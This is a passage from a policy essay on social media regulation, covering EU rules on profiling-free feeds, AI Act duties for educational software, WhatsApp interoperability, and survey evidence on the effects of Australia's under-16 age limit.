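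A feed without profiling may still be narrow. TikTok's shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, which may suit a teenager with unusual interests less well than the personalised feed. Such a feed also still includes accounts that people followed after an algorithm suggested them. The right to a feed without profiling is most useful for helping people find out what the profiling was doing.

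Companies can also make it tiresome to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make that choice last under the EU's Digital Services Act, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the same Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Without such access, outsiders can't check what the new options change.

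The EU's AI Act classes some software that makes decisions about people as high-risk. In education, this includes software that decides on admission, assesses what someone has learned, judges what level of education they may enter, or watches for cheating in tests. Assessment counts even when it is used to steer the learning process, which seems to describe a mastery gate. The Act also lists software that targets job advertisements or filters job applications, but not software that only recommends a university.

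The EU will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and allow human oversight. Much of this resembles the first step of Ratti and Graves's audit, except that a regulator can demand to see the result. But the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so nobody yet knows whether they will protect pupils.

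Whether the Act's rules apply depends largely on what the developer says a product is for. They cover a company that sells schools a tutor for assessment, but may not cover a general chatbot that a pupil uses for the same purpose at home. The requirements also apply mainly to one system at a time. In Fishkin's terms, they address whether a bottleneck is legitimate but do little about how severe it is. A placement program could meet every requirement and still be the only way into a course.

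### Messages between rival apps

Interoperability lets people communicate across competing services, as they do by e-mail. It addresses network effects, which controls and explanations do not. In the campus experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, students minded losing TikTok much more when everyone else kept it. If a student without an app could still receive messages her friends sent from it, she would lose less.

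Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Meta to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger if they ask. The requirement first covered messages and files between two people, was extended to group chats in 2025 and is due to cover calls in 2027. In November 2025, WhatsApp announced links in Europe with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiku, for users who switch the feature on. Signal and Threema, which compete with WhatsApp on privacy, had declined to connect because they feared weaker protection for their users.

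We don't yet know whether people will use the links or whether anyone will leave WhatsApp because of them. The rule also doesn't cover the part of social media that students wanted help to leave. It applies to messages but not posts, so a student society that announces its meetings only in Instagram posts still excludes people without an account. The Act required the Commission to consider extending the rule to social networks.

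### Age limits as bottlenecks

Australia has done the opposite and deliberately closed a route. Since 10 December 2025, certain platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator lists ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and Reddit, but not messaging services such as WhatsApp. A platform that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, while children and parents face no penalty.

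The age limit is itself a bottleneck. It is pervasive because it affects every child in the country on several platforms at once. As written, it is also strict, because no child can get an exemption for being careful or for having nobody nearby to talk to. Its legitimacy depends on how well age indicates readiness to use social media.

The platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). The Star's *'A minute to get around it'* (2026) reports that they blocked a further 310,000 by early March. The effect on children was much smaller than one would expect from these figures. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) draws on a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, conducted shortly before the limit began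 and again about three months later.

| Australian children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest, which is not on the list | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Said children without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
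| Of social media users, those whose parents didn't know | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Adding up the accounts on each platform gives an average of 1.36 per child before the limit and 1.10 afterwards. Australia has about two million children of this age, so they lost roughly half a million accounts that they used. Unless many children gave false answers, most of the 4.7 million accounts were probably dormant or duplicates, or children have replaced them.

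Children who still had accounts seldom needed elaborate workarounds. About half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 per cent had given their age as 16 or over. Sleep, self-esteem and well-being did not change. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no significant change in AI chatbot use either, although children used messaging apps and online games more often. The survey had no comparison group, and some differences may be seasonal because the first round ran into the summer holidays while the second fell in term time.

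In an independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 teenagers and compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should otherwise be much alike. After three months, more than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used the restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16, but the researchers found no clear jump at age 16 itself.

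This test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Barnes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a drop in daily use from 90 to 45 per cent. Their method also assumes that the age limit affects only people below it. But if 15-year-olds leave an app, it becomes less useful to their friends who have just turned 16. Both groups would then change, and comparing them would understate the effect.

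Neither study can show what a well-enforced limit would do, for good or ill, because most children with accounts kept them.

### The arguments for and against an age limit

The best argument for an age limit is that it could free children from the product market trap, because they would all leave at once. One child told the regulator that the limit "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". The share of children who think others are missing out fell, which fits this argument, but few accounts disappeared, and news coverage may explain the fall just as well. About two-thirds of parents supported the limit both before and after it began.

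An age limit also shuts nobody out for life, so it resembles the annual algorithm in the thought experiment by Jain and colleagues more than the contest for warriors. According to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), the government compares the limit to minimum drinking ages. The comparison is imperfect, because social media have uses in friendship, learning and work that alcohol lacks.

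Families raised those losses with the regulator. Before the limit began, one child with a job worried about swapping shifts, because the staff did this on Snapchat. Others feared losing touch with relatives overseas, and a parent expected children in rural areas to become more isolated. Three months later, about 20 per cent of children reported a negative effect and 12 per cent a positive one, while 65 per cent had noticed none. The most common complaint was that it had become harder to communicate and feel connected.

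Removing accounts may also take away the wrong part of social media, the part that serves affiliation. A child without an account can still watch strangers' videos on platforms that show them to anyone, but she can't follow her friends or post anything for them. Messaging apps make up for some of this, and one parent described a daughter who exchanged phone numbers with her friends and started a group chat before the limit began. That works for keeping up with existing friends, but less well for a teenager who hopes to find people like her online.

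Another drawback of the limit is that parents have become less aware of their children's social media use. A child who hides her account may be slower to ask for help when something goes wrong there. Before the limit, 35 per cent of parents whose 10- to 12-year-olds used social media did not know their children used it, and afterwards the share was 49 per cent. The regulator notes that publicity about the law may have made parents unusually alert during the first survey.

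Other objections concern rights. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, challenged the law in the High Court, which was due to hear both cases on 3 and 4 November 2026. They argue that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit's lawyer called it a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Reddit also raises privacy concerns, since a platform can't identify children without checking other users' ages too. The mother of one campaigner said that young people would not learn to recognise dangers online. The communications minister, Anika Wells, answered that children have a right to be free from harm.

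Other governments are acting before the results are known. The British government announced in June 2026 that it would introduce an age limit of 16, and The Conversation's *Is Australia's social media ban for under 16s working?* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date. It also lists France, Malaysia, Indonesia and Greece among the countries pursuing similar bans. Australia's government said in June that it was considering a stronger law because so many children had kept their accounts.

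Stricter enforcement would make both the benefits and the losses larger. The Australian regulator plans further surveys up to two years after the start. Their larger samples may allow it to report separately on children with disabilities, from minorities and in remote areas, who may have the most to lose.
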